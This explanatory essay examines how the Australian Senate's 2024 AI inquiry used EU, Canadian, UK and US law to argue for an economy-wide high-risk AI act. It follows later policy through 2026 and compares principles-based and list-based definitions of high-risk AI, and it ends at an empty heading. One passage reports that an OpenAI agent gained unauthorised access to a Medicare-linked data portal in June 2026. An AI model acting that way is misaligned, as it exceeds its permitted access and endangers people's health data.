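# How the Australian Senate's AI inquiry used overseas laws to argue for an economy-wide AI act

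## The inquiry and the overseas rules it described

The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence was a temporary committee of the Australian Senate, the upper house of the federal parliament. Through 2024 it took evidence on how Australians were using AI, what could go wrong and what the government should do about it. Australia then had no general AI statute, but older laws, such as those on privacy, consumer protection, discrimination and medical devices, applied to AI much as they applied to anything else. In its *Final report* (2024), the committee recommended a single new act for high-risk AI in every sector of the economy. AI is "high-risk" in this sense if its use or capability could cause harm serious enough to justify special duties. The committee argued, in part, that such an act would fit what the European Union, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States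 were doing or planning. The Australian Government (2026) replied sixteen months later that established laws would remain the foundation for regulating AI.

### The committee and its recommendations

The Senate created the committee on 26 March 2024 and gave it seven terms of reference. *Introduction and background* (2024), published by the committee, lists these terms, including bias and error, threats to democracy, and the environmental effects of AI. Overseas law was within the inquiry's scope from the start, because item (c) was "emerging international approaches to mitigating AI risks".

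The committee held six public hearings between May and September, five in Canberra and one in Sydney. By its own count it received 245 public submissions, although its list of *Submissions and additional information* marks the last of them as confidential. It was due to report by 19 September. Two days before that deadline the Senate gave it until 26 November, so that it could consider how generative AI had affected the US election. It tabled the final report on the new due date, as the law firm MinterEllison records in *Increased AI regulation?*

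Six senators sat on the committee when it reported, according to its *Members* page. Two were from the governing Labor party, including the chair, Tony Sheldon, and two were from the opposition Coalition, James McGrath and Linda Reynolds. The other two were the deputy chair, David Shoebridge of the Greens, and David Pocock, an independent. Labor therefore could not pass a report on its own. In their *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Reynolds disagreed with the majority and argued that AI policy should protect security, intellectual property and democratic institutions without infringing on the opportunities AI presents. The Greens and Pocock attached additional comments instead.

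The majority report contains 13 recommendations. The first three concern the new act, and the committee argues for them in the second chapter, *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*:

- Recommendation 1 is that the government introduce dedicated, "whole-of-economy" legislation for high-risk uses of AI, following Option 3 in a government consultation paper.
- Recommendation 2 is that the act define high-risk uses by general principles, supplemented by a non-exhaustive list of named uses.
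- Recommendation 3 is that this list include general-purpose AI models, which people can use or adapt for many purposes, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

### The proposals paper

The committee chose from options in the government's proposals paper on mandatory guardrails rather than designing its own law. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), in September, while the inquiry was still running.

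The guardrails are ten duties for developers, who build or adapt AI models and systems, and for deployers, who supply or use a system to provide a product or service. An organisation with a high-risk system would have to:

1. publish an accountability process, with clear roles and a plan for complying with the law;
2. identify and reduce risks;
3. secure the system and manage the quality and origin of its data;
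4. test the system before release and monitor it afterwards;
5. keep humans able to oversee it and intervene;
6. tell people when AI makes or informs decisions about them, when they are dealing with AI, and when content comes from AI;
7. let affected people challenge the results;
8. share information with other firms in the supply chain;
9. keep records that outsiders can check;
10. undergo a conformity assessment, a check that it has met the other duties.

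The developer, an outside assessor or a regulator could carry out that last check before the system reached the market, and the organisation would have to repeat it periodically. This matters for the choice among the options because many existing Australian laws apply only after harm has occurred, and they apply to the business using a system, not the company that built it.

The department drew much of this from abroad. It matched the accountability duty to clauses in the Canadian bill and the EU act, and followed the EU act on data governance and record-keeping. It proposed a "best efforts" standard, close to Canada's, for labelling AI-generated content because the labelling techniques were still immature. It wanted the rules to be interoperable, meaning similar enough across countries that a firm complying with one set can readily comply with another.

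The department then offered three ways to make the guardrails binding.

Option 1 was to adapt existing laws one at a time. Each government agency would review its own legislation and add any missing guardrails. Businesses and regulators already know these laws, and a firm in a single sector would face little duplication. But agencies could add duties that apply before a product reaches the market only where the existing law allows for them, as the law on therapeutic goods does. The department likened this option to the approach of Rishi Sunak's government in the UK, and noted that Sunak's successor had since announced legislation.

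Option 2 was framework legislation. One act would define high-risk AI and set out the guardrails, but its provisions would have no effect until parliament amended other laws to refer to them. Existing regulators would then enforce the guardrails using the penalties they already had. The department's example was an Australian law, the Regulatory Powers (Standard Provisions) Act 2014, which contains standard monitoring and enforcement powers for use under other acts.

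Option 3 was an AI act with its own enforceable duties, the economy-wide act that the committee would endorse. An independent regulator would oversee it, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers. The EU and Canada had both pursued AI-specific legislation, but the department described Option 3 as "more closely modelled on the Canadian approach". Canada's carve-outs appealed to the department because it saw duplicate obligations as the main danger of Option 3. The Canadian bill left out AI in medical devices because other legislation already regulated them, and an Australian act could likewise exempt areas where a sector's own law met or exceeded the same standard.

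So Recommendation 1 can be traced to a fairly specific foreign source, the Canadian text, which was less settled than the EU act because it was still a bill.

### The overseas models in November 2024

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and covers all 27 member states. It sorts AI uses by risk and bans a few, including social scoring (rating people on their behaviour) and systems that infer sensitive traits from biometric data. High-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, are lawful but must meet requirements on testing, transparency and accountability. Some transparency duties, such as telling people they are dealing with a machine, also apply to lower-risk systems. The Act adds no obligations for most other applications, and it has separate rules for general-purpose models.

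Hardly any of the act applied when the committee reported. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the bans would apply six months after the act entered into force, the rules on general-purpose models after 12 months, and most of the rest after 24 months, with up to 36 for high-risk systems. Even the bans were more than two months away, so nobody could say from experience how the act worked or what it cost.

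The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of a larger digital bill. The act would have set safety and human rights standards for "high-impact" systems, Canada's term for high-risk AI, made some reckless uses of AI a crime, and created a new regulator to work with existing ones. In November 2023 the responsible minister proposed amendments to list classes of high-impact systems and extend the bill to general-purpose systems. The House of Commons was still considering the bill in September 2024, and it never passed.

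The UK took a different approach under Sunak's government, which published a white paper in March 2023 with five principles covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and people's ability to contest decisions and get redress. Existing regulators were to interpret and apply the principles in their own fields, with guidance and extra resources from central government. By February 2024 the government was also considering binding requirements for developers of highly capable general-purpose systems. Keir Starmer's government, elected that July, promised legislation for those developing "the most powerful AI models" but had not published a bill by November.

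The United States had no comprehensive federal AI statute, but President Biden had issued an executive order on AI in October 2023. An executive order directs federal agencies under powers the president already has, and a later president can revoke it. Biden's order required developers of general-purpose models above certain capability thresholds to report information to the government, and it directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop guidelines for evaluating AI.

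Colorado had gone further than the federal government. Its Senate Bill 24-205, which became law in May 2024, required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Deployers would have to run a risk management programme, assess the impact of their systems and notify the people affected. The state's attorney general would enforce the act, which was due to take effect in February 2026. It is the American measure most like what the committee wanted, though it focuses mainly on discrimination, and the Australian proposals covered a much wider range of harms.

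Singapore relied on voluntary frameworks and a testing toolkit. China used binding regulations for particular technologies, such as recommendation algorithms and generative AI. South Korea relied on its data protection law and rules for individual sectors.

### Where the committee got its information

The committee's survey of these rules takes up paragraphs 2.93 to 2.131 of its report. Of the survey's 23 footnotes, 22 cite submissions or witnesses' written answers, one cites the proposals paper, and none cites a foreign law.

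The committee quoted Universities Australia, the universities' peak body, on the content of the EU act. It used the Human Rights Law Centre, an advocacy organisation, for AIDA, and the Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, for the UK white paper. The main description of Biden's order came from the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, a business lobby. Most of the footnoted material on China and South Korea comes from one research centre at the Australian National University. Even the choice of which advanced economies to look at came from a submission by CSIRO, the national science agency.

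This is a proper approach, since Senate committees report on the evidence people bring them, and the committee said openly that it was setting out measures "highlighted by submitters". But it means the coverage depends on what submitters happened to mention. Several entries have little to do with regulation: supercomputer access for European start-ups, a British computing cluster, a Canadian package for computing power, and an American pilot that gives researchers data and equipment. The description of the EU act is also slightly out of date. Universities Australia had written that the act "will split" AI into three categories of risk, and the committee reproduced this after the act had commenced. The three categories leave out the transparency duties for lower-risk systems.

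The committee had better material available. At a hearing in August, Shoebridge asked for a comparison of how the Canadian and EU acts might apply in Australia. Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian policy group, and Harmony Intelligence, a company that appeared with it, supplied a comparative legal analysis on 30 August. Pocock asked the industry department about the EU act and received a fact sheet on 11 September. Both documents are in the committee's list of submissions and additional information, but the survey, where a reader would look for this legal detail, cites neither.

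### Errors and gaps in the survey

Three statements in the survey are wrong, to different degrees.

The committee dated the UK white paper to March 2022, but the Department of Industry, Science and Resources correctly gives March 2023. The title in the survey, *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*, belongs to an earlier British policy paper from July 2022, so the committee seems to have confused the two documents. This doesn't affect its argument, because both documents took the same approach, which the committee correctly described as combining principles, existing regulators and some central coordination.

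The committee also misdated NIST's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework to July 2024 and described it as partly a response to Biden's order. NIST released the framework in January 2023, nine months before the order. The committee's description fits a companion profile on generative AI, which NIST released in July 2024. The mistake wrongly suggests that the order helped prompt the framework, but it doesn't make American law look stricter than it was, because both documents are voluntary.

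The committee made a more serious error about the order itself. Quoting the Chamber of Commerce, it wrote that the order regulated AI by mandating, among other things, "the passage of data privacy legislation". Only Congress can pass a federal statute, so Biden could only ask for one. A reader who took the sentence at face value would think that the United States was closer to binding national rules than it was, and the committee later counted the US among the jurisdictions whose approaches an Australian act would match. The next paragraph of the survey limits the misunderstanding. There the committee drew on the Law Council to explain that the order centred on guidelines rather than EU-style enforcement. The committee did not mention in the survey that a new president could revoke the order. It had delayed its report because of the US election and discussed deepfakes and disinformation in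 that election in its first chapter, but it did not consider in either the first or second chapter what the result might mean for American AI policy.

In its introduction, the committee also misdated its own interim report to October 2023, five months before the Senate created the committee. The Australian Government gives the correct date, October 2024. These date errors look like proofreading mistakes and would be a poor reason to reject the recommendations.

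The survey's omissions bear more directly on the recommendations. It omits the EU's rules for general-purpose models, although Recommendation 3 is about those models. It also describes AIDA without the November 2023 amendments, which contained Canada's list of high-impact systems and its provisions on general-purpose systems, and are therefore relevant to both Recommendations 2 and 3. The proposals paper covers all of this, with references to the legal texts, and the committee cited that paper repeatedly elsewhere in the chapter. Most likely, the committee saw no need to repeat the proposals paper and compiled its survey separately from the submissions. Even on that charitable explanation, the report lacks the comparison its argument needed.

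One omission even worked against the committee, as the survey's entries on South Korea do not mention any plan for a specific AI act. Later in the same chapter, the committee quotes an earlier government document that lists Korea, alongside the EU and Canada, as pursuing one.

The committee does not describe Colorado's act. It names the state only once, in brackets after "the US", in paragraph 2.171, where it lists cohesion with other jurisdictions among the benefits of an economy-wide act. That paragraph also names the UK, presumably because of Starmer's promised AI bill. The survey's one sentence on the bill records the intention to introduce it, but does not mention that the government had promised requirements only for developers of the most powerful models, a far narrower target than high-risk uses of AI across a whole economy.

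## Whether overseas laws support a single act

The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence appealed to foreign law twice, first to support regulating AI according to its risk and then to support doing so through one act. Overseas practice in 2024 supported the first claim fairly well and the second much less. Most of the committee's argument for Option 3 (paragraphs 2.165 to 2.171) is about Australian law, and the paragraph that names Colorado comes at the end.

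### The majority's case

The committee reported "broad support" for risk-based regulation in the evidence it received. It added that major overseas jurisdictions were taking the same approach, and that this would help Australia's AI industry develop alongside theirs.

The committee then had to choose how to make the guardrails binding. It reasoned roughly as follows:

1. The threats from high-risk AI are so broad and so large that the response has to cover the whole economy.
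2. Adapting existing laws one at a time (Option 1) would produce siloed, inconsistent rules and make existing gaps worse.
3. If parliament reforms one area after another, the areas it leaves until later may lose out, and some rights may "fall through the cracks". Parliament would also have to keep revising many statutes as the technology changed.
4. A single act avoids these problems. It also leaves parliament free to amend particular laws, such as those on workplace safety, where the committee wanted changes anyway.
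5. An act might duplicate existing duties. But three benefits outweigh this: coordination and coverage across the economy, regulatory efficiency, and "cohesion" with the approaches or intended approaches of the EU, Canada, the UK and the US "(including Colorado)".

Steps 2 and 3 make a good case against Option 1. They are weaker against Option 2, framework legislation, because parliament could still update the guardrails in one place. The committee also saw merit in Option 2. Its real weakness is that covering each sector would depend on amending that sector's own laws. The committee could have used this point to justify preferring Option 3, but it never directly compared Options 2 and 3.

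The case for cohesion with overseas rules came mostly from submissions. Deloitte Australia, a consulting and accounting firm, argued that compatible rules make it simpler for firms to operate in several countries and harder for them to exploit differences between those countries' rules. The committee also quoted a 2023 government discussion paper, which warned that Australia's ability to use AI supplied from overseas would depend partly on how consistent its rules were with those of other countries. The same passage noted that other countries' early responses varied.

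The committee presented two submitters as supporters of an EU-style act. The Regional Universities Network thought the EU's risk-based approach looked compatible with what the Australian Government had already said it would do. The Human Rights Law Centre recommended the EU model because it makes developers and deployers document their systems and identify AI-generated content. Both praised what the EU requires of companies, but a government could impose the same requirements through several statutes, so their support is only weak evidence that Australia needs a single act.

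*Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* (2024) supported all the recommendations and asked the government to introduce guardrails legislation in the next sitting period. Pocock's reasons were domestic: AI use was growing, consultation on the guardrails had closed in early October, and parliament was entering its last sitting week of the year and perhaps of the term.

The Australian Greens complained that the report recommended no overarching strategy to bring Australia "into line with the UK, Europe, California or other jurisdictions". They were objecting mainly to the focus on high-risk AI, which they thought neglected everyday uses that also carry some risk, rather than to the majority's claim of cohesion. They wanted a national strategy covering investment, the workforce and environmental goals. The UK had published a national AI strategy in 2021 but had no general AI statute for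 Australia to match, so the Greens' complaint gives little support to Option 3.

### The case for using existing laws first

McGrath and Reynolds said they did "not necessarily oppose" an AI act. They wanted one only as a "last resort", to fill gaps that amendments to existing laws could not. They expected any act to hurt private sector productivity at a time when Australia's productivity growth had nearly stalled.

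Existing law already covers many of the harms people fear from AI, such as discrimination, misleading conduct and misuse of personal information. Lorraine Finlay, the Human Rights Commissioner, told the committee that discrimination law already extends to new technology and that its general principles don't change. She wanted governments to adapt existing laws first, then identify any remaining gaps and legislate for those. On this view, a general act comes too early because nobody can tell how much of it is necessary until someone has reviewed the existing laws.

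The other main objection was that an AI act would duplicate existing regulation. The public broadcaster SBS said Australia did not necessarily need an EU-style act because it already had relevant frameworks. The Financial Services Council, an industry body, warned against "red tape" where a sector's own regulation already dealt with the risk. DIGI, which represents digital companies, wanted the government to clarify and strengthen existing laws before passing any specific to AI. A bank that uses AI to assess loans, for example, already answers to financial, privacy and discrimination regulators. A new AI regulator might require it to document the same decision again in a different form.

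The committee attributed the arguments for existing laws "particularly" to the big technology companies that develop general-purpose models. That is a little unfair, because supporters of existing laws also included a human rights commissioner, a broadcaster and the Governance Institute of Australia.

The proposals paper gave the best reply to these objections. It found that many existing laws are written on the assumption that a human is acting or deciding, so it is unclear who is responsible when an AI system does. A person harmed by a system may also be unable to prove it without knowing how the system works. These gaps recur across many sectors, and there seems little reason for parliament to fix them separately in each one. The Coalition senators attacked the government for doing nothing and quoted its admission that existing laws do not adequately prevent harm from AI, yet their own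 approach would delay general legislation until the government had worked through a long list of statutes.

Both sides could cite overseas laws. The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry told the committee that the EU's AI act overlapped with the EU's data protection law and could lead to duplicated requirements. This was evidence of the problem the committee hoped to minimise, and it came from the committee's leading example.

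The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, had recommended against AI rules that were inconsistent with, or stricter than, those overseas. The committee cited this advice, which it knew of through the Australian Institute of Company Directors, among calls for compatible rules. An Australian act modelled on the EU's would be no stricter than the EU's, but it would be much stricter than any national rules in force in the UK or the US. Whether the advice favoured Option 3 therefore depended on which countries Australia was compared with, and on what those countries did next.

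### The comparison in November 2024

When the committee reported, the EU had an act, Canada had a bill, the UK had promised narrower legislation, and the US had an executive order and one state act. So only the EU had enacted anything like Option 3 for a whole economy, though Canada intended to. The UK is an odd example, because the proposals paper had used its reliance on existing regulators to illustrate Option 1. The committee's phrase "approaches or intended approaches" makes its sentence defensible, but it gives an enacted law and a promise equal weight.

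The American example was also clearly at risk, because Donald Trump had won the presidential election three weeks before the committee reported and his party's platform had promised to repeal Biden's AI order. The Coalition senators at least recognised that the election mattered, and had reserved their position on the interim report's recommendations about AI in elections until they could assess American policy after the vote.

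Even if all four jurisdictions had passed acts, Australia could have gained much of the benefit of interoperability without choosing Option 3. Interoperability depends mostly on what the rules require. A company that sells hiring software in both Germany and Australia wants to run one set of tests and keep one set of records that both governments accept. All three options in the proposals paper would have imposed the same ten guardrails, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources had drawn up partly from the EU and Canadian texts.

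A single act (Option 3) would still have had some advantages. Under Option 1, agencies might write slightly different versions of each guardrail, and a foreign company would then have to check its compliance sector by sector. Under Option 3, one regulator could also decide for the whole economy whether to accept a foreign conformity assessment. These are good reasons to prefer Option 3 to Option 1, but weaker reasons to prefer it to Option 2, which would also have given every sector the same definitions and guardrails.

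### What the other governments did next

Almost every example the committee relied on became weaker within two years:

- Canada's bill died on 6 January 2025, six weeks after the committee reported, when the government prorogued parliament. Evan Solomon, whom the next government appointed as minister for AI, said that June that Canada would put more weight on adopting AI and less on regulating it.
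- The UK government had still not introduced its promised bill by the end of 2025. The ADM+S Centre's *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, a commentary from an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, lists both the UK and the US as countries with no comprehensive AI regulation.
- Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. In December 2025 he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, in an order that criticised Colorado's act. The ADM+S Centre goes too far in saying that he has "prohibited" most state regulation of private AI, because a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order.
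- Colorado's legislature postponed the state's act from February to June 2026. It then replaced the act, before it had taken effect, with a narrower law on automated decisions.
- The EU kept its act but delayed the part most relevant to Recommendation 1. Most high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to move them to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

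In South Korea, by contrast, the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, a month after the committee reported, and the act took effect on 22 January 2026. It places duties on operators of "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, energy and lending, and requires them to tell users about generative AI. The penalties are modest, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. Even so, the act is the best overseas evidence for Option 3, because it shows that a medium-sized economy in Australia's region, with large technology companies of its own, decided it could regulate high-risk AI through one national act. The committee did not name South Korea as a model.

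The ADM+S Centre adds Japan and Taiwan to the countries with new AI laws. Japan's 2025 act is weak support for the committee because it mainly promotes AI, contains no penalties for companies, and has nothing like the guardrails.

The committee can't be blamed for failing to predict all of this. But it knew that it was relying on a bill, a promise and an order that a new president could cancel, and it didn't give them less weight for that reason. By 2026 a government that wanted to match the four jurisdictions in the committee's list would have had little reason to pass an economy-wide act, except to ease trade with the EU. The domestic half of the majority's case is unaffected, because any gaps in how Australian laws cover decisions made by AI systems don't depend on overseas laws.

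### What Australia chose

In 2025 the Productivity Commission took a firmer position. According to the news report *Australia to 'Accelerate' Broad Adoption of AI Under New National Plan* (2025), the commission called for the government to put the guardrails on hold until it had finished reviewing current laws, and warned that the guardrails could stifle a potential $116 billion boost to the economy. Finlay and the Coalition senators had wanted a similar sequence.

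The government largely agreed. The Guardian's *Labor Rejects Standalone AI Legislation* (2025) reported the decision on 30 November, and the government released its National AI Plan two days later. The plan relies on existing laws, with targeted changes where they fall short. Its section on regulation, *Keep Australians safe*, lists measures such as further restrictions on "nudify" apps, possible reforms to tackle algorithmic bias, and separate reviews of health care and medical device software. This is close to Option 1, but the plan does not commit to putting all ten guardrails into each law.

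The Australian Government formally responded to the committee on 1 April 2026. It addressed Recommendations 1 to 3 in a general discussion of safety and regulation, without accepting or rejecting them individually. The same discussion covered four other recommendations from the final report, three from the interim report and two of Pocock's. The government agreed that "a comprehensive regulatory approach is essential", but said that established laws would remain the foundation. It pointed out that many of these laws, including those on privacy, consumer protection and discrimination, already apply across the economy.

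That last point partly answers the majority's fear of fragmentation, since a law covering every business does not leave out whole sectors. But the government did not explain how those laws would supply what the guardrails were meant to add, such as testing before release. It also did not discuss any of the foreign AI laws the committee had cited. It still wanted interoperability for Australian industry, but it described its aim as aligning "international frameworks with domestic approaches", which is roughly the reverse of what the committee had proposed.

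The response also described a new Australian AI Safety Institute, funded with $29.8 million over four years. The institute would test advanced models, share its findings with ministers and regulators, and help them keep the law up to date. The government said the institute "will not be a regulator".

This settlement lasted about three months. In a media release of 15 July 2026, *AI in Australia's interests*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced national AI standards, to be legislated early in 2027, and a new Office of AI in his department. The New Daily (2026) reported that he had declared an end to the government's case-by-case approach. SBS reported that the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, said the office would create "more bureaucracy".

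The standards were much narrower than Option 3. They dealt mainly with large data centres and the training of AI models, and included a duty on data centres to underwrite their own new power supply. For other harms, the government kept to its earlier method of using separate laws. In its *AI Consumer safety priorities*, six ministers set out plans to deal with AI through laws on online safety, privacy, work and consumer protection. The Prime Minister promoted the new standards as the first of their kind in the world, which is a very different argument from cohesion.

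A security breach then led the government to go further. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and OpenAI did not report it until September. On 10 November Albanese announced a regulator for companies developing the most advanced AI, with power to impose significant penalties. *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents rapidly. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) adds that they will have to maintain security controls, deal with major risks from their models and publish safety frameworks. The government plans to put these duties into the same standards legislation.

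Australia is now likely to get an AI regulator and binding duties on AI developers, both of which the committee wanted, but they will not come in an economy-wide act. An employer that uses software to reject job applicants would still be regulated mainly by existing laws and any amendments parliament makes to them. From 10 December 2026, one such amendment will require organisations covered by the Privacy Act to disclose in their privacy policies if they use computer programs to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect people. Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, describes a series of obligations on separate timetables and warns that businesses may underestimate their combined effect because each looks narrow. The majority made a similar complaint about piecemeal reform.

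Parliament has also reopened the question of whether existing laws are good enough. In August it appointed a joint select committee on AI, which is due to report on 30 November 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) lists the adequacy of existing laws among the matters for review, along with copyright, consumer protection and national security.

Of the overseas plans the Senate committee cited in 2024, the UK's promised bill for developers of the most powerful models is the closest to Australia's new legislation.

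## Defining high-risk AI by principles or by a list

Whichever statute contains the guardrails must define the systems they apply to. Too narrow a definition leaves harmful systems unregulated, while too broad a definition makes firms test and document software that poses little danger. A principles-based definition gives general tests of harm, which someone has to apply to each system. A list-based definition names the regulated uses, such as screening job applicants. The EU and Canada had chosen lists, the proposals paper put forward principles, and the Senate committee recommended a combination.

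### The six principles

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed that anyone judging whether a use of AI is high-risk must have regard to:

1. the risk of unjustified harm to a person's human rights, under Australian law or Australia's international obligations;
2. the risk to a person's physical or mental health or safety;
3. the risk of adverse legal effects, defamation or similarly significant effects on a person;
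4. the risk to groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups;
5. the risk to the broader economy, society, environment and rule of law;
6. the severity and extent of all these harms.

The last principle, severity, largely determines which systems count as high-risk, because almost any software that deals with people carries some risk of the other harms. To judge severity, an organisation could consider who might be affected and how many, how bad the consequences would be, and how likely they are. The department wanted organisations to weigh the principles as a whole, and it set no score or cut-off.

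Swinburne University of Technology supported a principles-based definition but thought the draft principles read more like a set of issues to consider. It suggested aligning them with Australia's existing AI Ethics Principles.

The severity test is also partly circular, because an organisation could take into account how well its existing safeguards reduce the risk. A firm might conclude that its testing and human oversight make a dangerous tool safe enough to fall outside the law, although the law exists to require testing and oversight. The department could have avoided this by asking firms to assess the risk before counting any safeguards.

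### The EU and Canadian lists

The EU AI Act has two routes to high-risk status. One covers AI in products that already have their own safety legislation, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. The other is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas. Canada's 2023 amendments would have given AIDA a schedule of seven classes of "high-impact" systems. The table condenses the department's comparison of the two lists.

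| Area | EU (Annex III) | Canada (proposed schedule) |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Remote identification, categorising people by sensitive traits, emotion recognition | Identification, except to authenticate someone who consents; assessing behaviour or state of mind |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and utilities | Not listed |
| Education | Admissions, marking, placing students, monitoring exams | Not listed |
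| Employment | Recruitment, promotion, dismissal, allocating tasks by personal traits, monitoring performance | Decisions about employment, including hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal |
| Services | Public benefits, credit scoring, life and health insurance, emergency calls | Whether to serve a person, with what, at what cost and in what order; health care and emergency services |
| Law enforcement | Predicting offending, polygraphs, assessing evidence, profiling | Helping peace officers use their powers |
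| Migration | Visas, asylum, border risk assessments | Not listed |
| Courts and elections | Researching and applying the law; influencing votes | Court and tribunal decisions about a party |
| Online content | Not listed | Moderating and ranking content |

Canada's schedule had fewer classes than the EU list, but they were often broader. The EU list covers particular services, such as credit and health insurance, while the Canadian schedule would have covered decisions about whether to provide an individual with any service.

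Any list of this kind will include some harmless tools. The EU act deals with this by exempting an Annex III system if it poses no significant risk because it does only one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work a person has already completed;
- detects patterns in past human decisions, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them;
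- prepares for an assessment that the list covers.

These exemptions do not cover a listed system that profiles people, meaning that it uses their personal data to evaluate things like their work performance, health or behaviour, so such a system is always high-risk. The department described this rule as a catch-all for any AI that profiles individuals, but the rule applies only to uses already listed in Annex III. For example, it does not make an online shop's system high-risk for profiling customers to recommend shoes.

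A list can also miss things, so both the EU and Canada provided ways to change theirs. The European Commission can add a use to Annex III if it is at least as dangerous to health, safety or fundamental rights as the uses already listed. But the new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas, and only new legislation can add an area. The Canadian cabinet could have added, changed or removed classes by regulation, and would have had to consider the risk to rights protected by the human rights treaties Canada has joined.

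So both lists rest on criteria much like the Australian principles, and much of the dispute is about who applies them. In the EU and Canada, legislators and officials would apply the criteria in advance to a whole class of systems, and a firm would then check whether its product belonged to that class. Under the Australian proposal, each developer or deployer would apply the criteria to its own product. EU providers do decide for themselves whether an exemption applies, but the 2024 act requires them to document that decision and register the system.

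### The committee's combination

In paragraph 2.173, the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence reasoned that a list alone might be too prescriptive and omit high-risk uses, particularly as the technology changes quickly, while principles alone might create uncertainty. Recommendation 2 therefore combines principles with a list, and describes the listed uses as "explicitly defined".

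The paragraph cites no foreign law, which is surprising because the argument for Recommendation 1 relied on cohesion with the EU and Canada, and both had chosen lists. The committee's combination of principles and a list would be only partly interoperable with their approach. If the Australian list copied Annex III, a company selling a high-risk system in Europe would know that it was high-risk in Australia too. A company whose system was not on the European list would still have to assess it separately for Australia.

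The committee named the Law Council and the Tech Council, which represents technology companies, as supporters of the combined approach. The Law Society of New South Wales' *Mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), which contributed to the Law Council's submission, recommended principles with non-exhaustive examples under each, and compared this to the guidance for Australia's critical infrastructure law. But the Law Council had reservations about the act that would contain the definition. The Law Council of Australia's summary of its submission, *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for Artificial Intelligence (AI) in High-risk Settings* (2024), preferred guardrails to "a comprehensive AI-specific Act at this early stage". The committee did not mention this disagreement with Recommendation 1 when it cited the Law Council in support of Recommendation 2.

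Other submitters held a wider range of views. In *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), the corporate regulator ASIC valued principles for their flexibility. The think tank Per Capita, in its *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), wanted the government to list high-risk settings. Many wanted a mix of principles and a list, but they disagreed about what the list should do. In *Mandatory guardrails for high risk AI* (2024), Science and Technology Australia argued that a specific list would give certainty to research and industry. Swinburne wanted an updatable list that would illustrate the principles but not determine the definition of high risk.

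Recommendation 2 doesn't settle whether listed uses are automatically high-risk or only examples of uses that may be. Automatic classification would give firms certainty, but parliament would need exemptions like the EU's for harmless tools. If the list only gives examples, a firm could argue that its product is different, and much of the uncertainty would return. The words "explicitly defined" suggest that listed uses would be automatically high-risk, but the committee also called them "examples" and proposed no exemptions.

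Parliament used the illustrative version that same week, when it passed the Privacy Act amendment on automated decisions. The amendment sets a general test of significant effects and gives examples, such as decisions about benefits and contracts. But it only requires disclosure, so misjudging whether it applies would have much smaller consequences for a firm than misjudging whether the guardrails apply.

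### Whether the list is redundant

McGrath and Reynolds complained, fairly, that the majority had not examined Recommendation 2 in much detail. They also argued that sufficiently robust principles would already cover every high-risk use, making a list redundant.

A list adds no coverage if the principles already capture every high-risk use, but it can still save people from arguing about clear cases. An employer buying software to rank applicants could check the list instead of commissioning a legal opinion, and a regulator would only have to prove what the software was for. This works only if listed uses are automatically high-risk, or at least presumed to be.

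The Coalition senators had a better point about Recommendation 5, which would make the definition clearly include AI that "impacts on the rights of people at work". They opposed this as a blanket rule, saying that not all uses of AI by people at work were high-risk. The recommendation is narrower than that, covering effects on workers' rights rather than everything workers do with AI. Still, it is much less precise than the employment entry in Annex III, and a broad entry would undermine the certainty that a list is meant to provide.

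The Human Technology Institute (2024), a centre at the University of Technology Sydney, made the most detailed case against relying on a list alone. Edward Santow, who co-wrote its submission, had also sat on the expert group that advised the department on high-risk AI. The institute wanted a matrix in which use in a sensitive setting, such as policing or employment, would be a sign that a system was high-risk but not enough to classify it that way. Assessors would also weigh the likely harm, the benefits and any safeguards.

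It gave two examples of how a list could go wrong. Software that manages stationery in a hospital might count as high-risk because it is used in health care, while a supermarket tool that secretly matches shoppers' faces to their social media profiles might not, because supermarkets seem harmless. These examples are stronger objections to a list of sectors than to the lists the EU and Canada wrote. Annex III does not cover hospital stationery, and both lists cover biometric identification in any setting. The first example applies more to the Canadian schedule, which referred broadly to "matters relating to health care".

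The institute also warned that firms might try to stay off a list by misdescribing how customers will use their systems. Principles offer no obvious protection against this, because a firm that would mislabel its product could also understate the product's risks. The committee reported a warning from an earlier government consultation that self-assessment can lead firms to underestimate risk. Conscientious firms will make mistakes too, as the institute acknowledged, because weighing so many factors takes judgement. A principles-based law would therefore need to let someone other than the firm check the firm's assessment.

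The institute proposed such a check, in which firms would assess themselves first and a regulator or other independent body could then confirm or change the result. This review might be voluntary in most cases and compulsory in some, such as weapons. A minister could also designate particular systems as high-risk or prohibited where they unjustifiably restricted human rights. Recommendation 2 contains neither safeguard, and adding both would probably have improved it more than refining the principles.

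### How the EU list has worked so far

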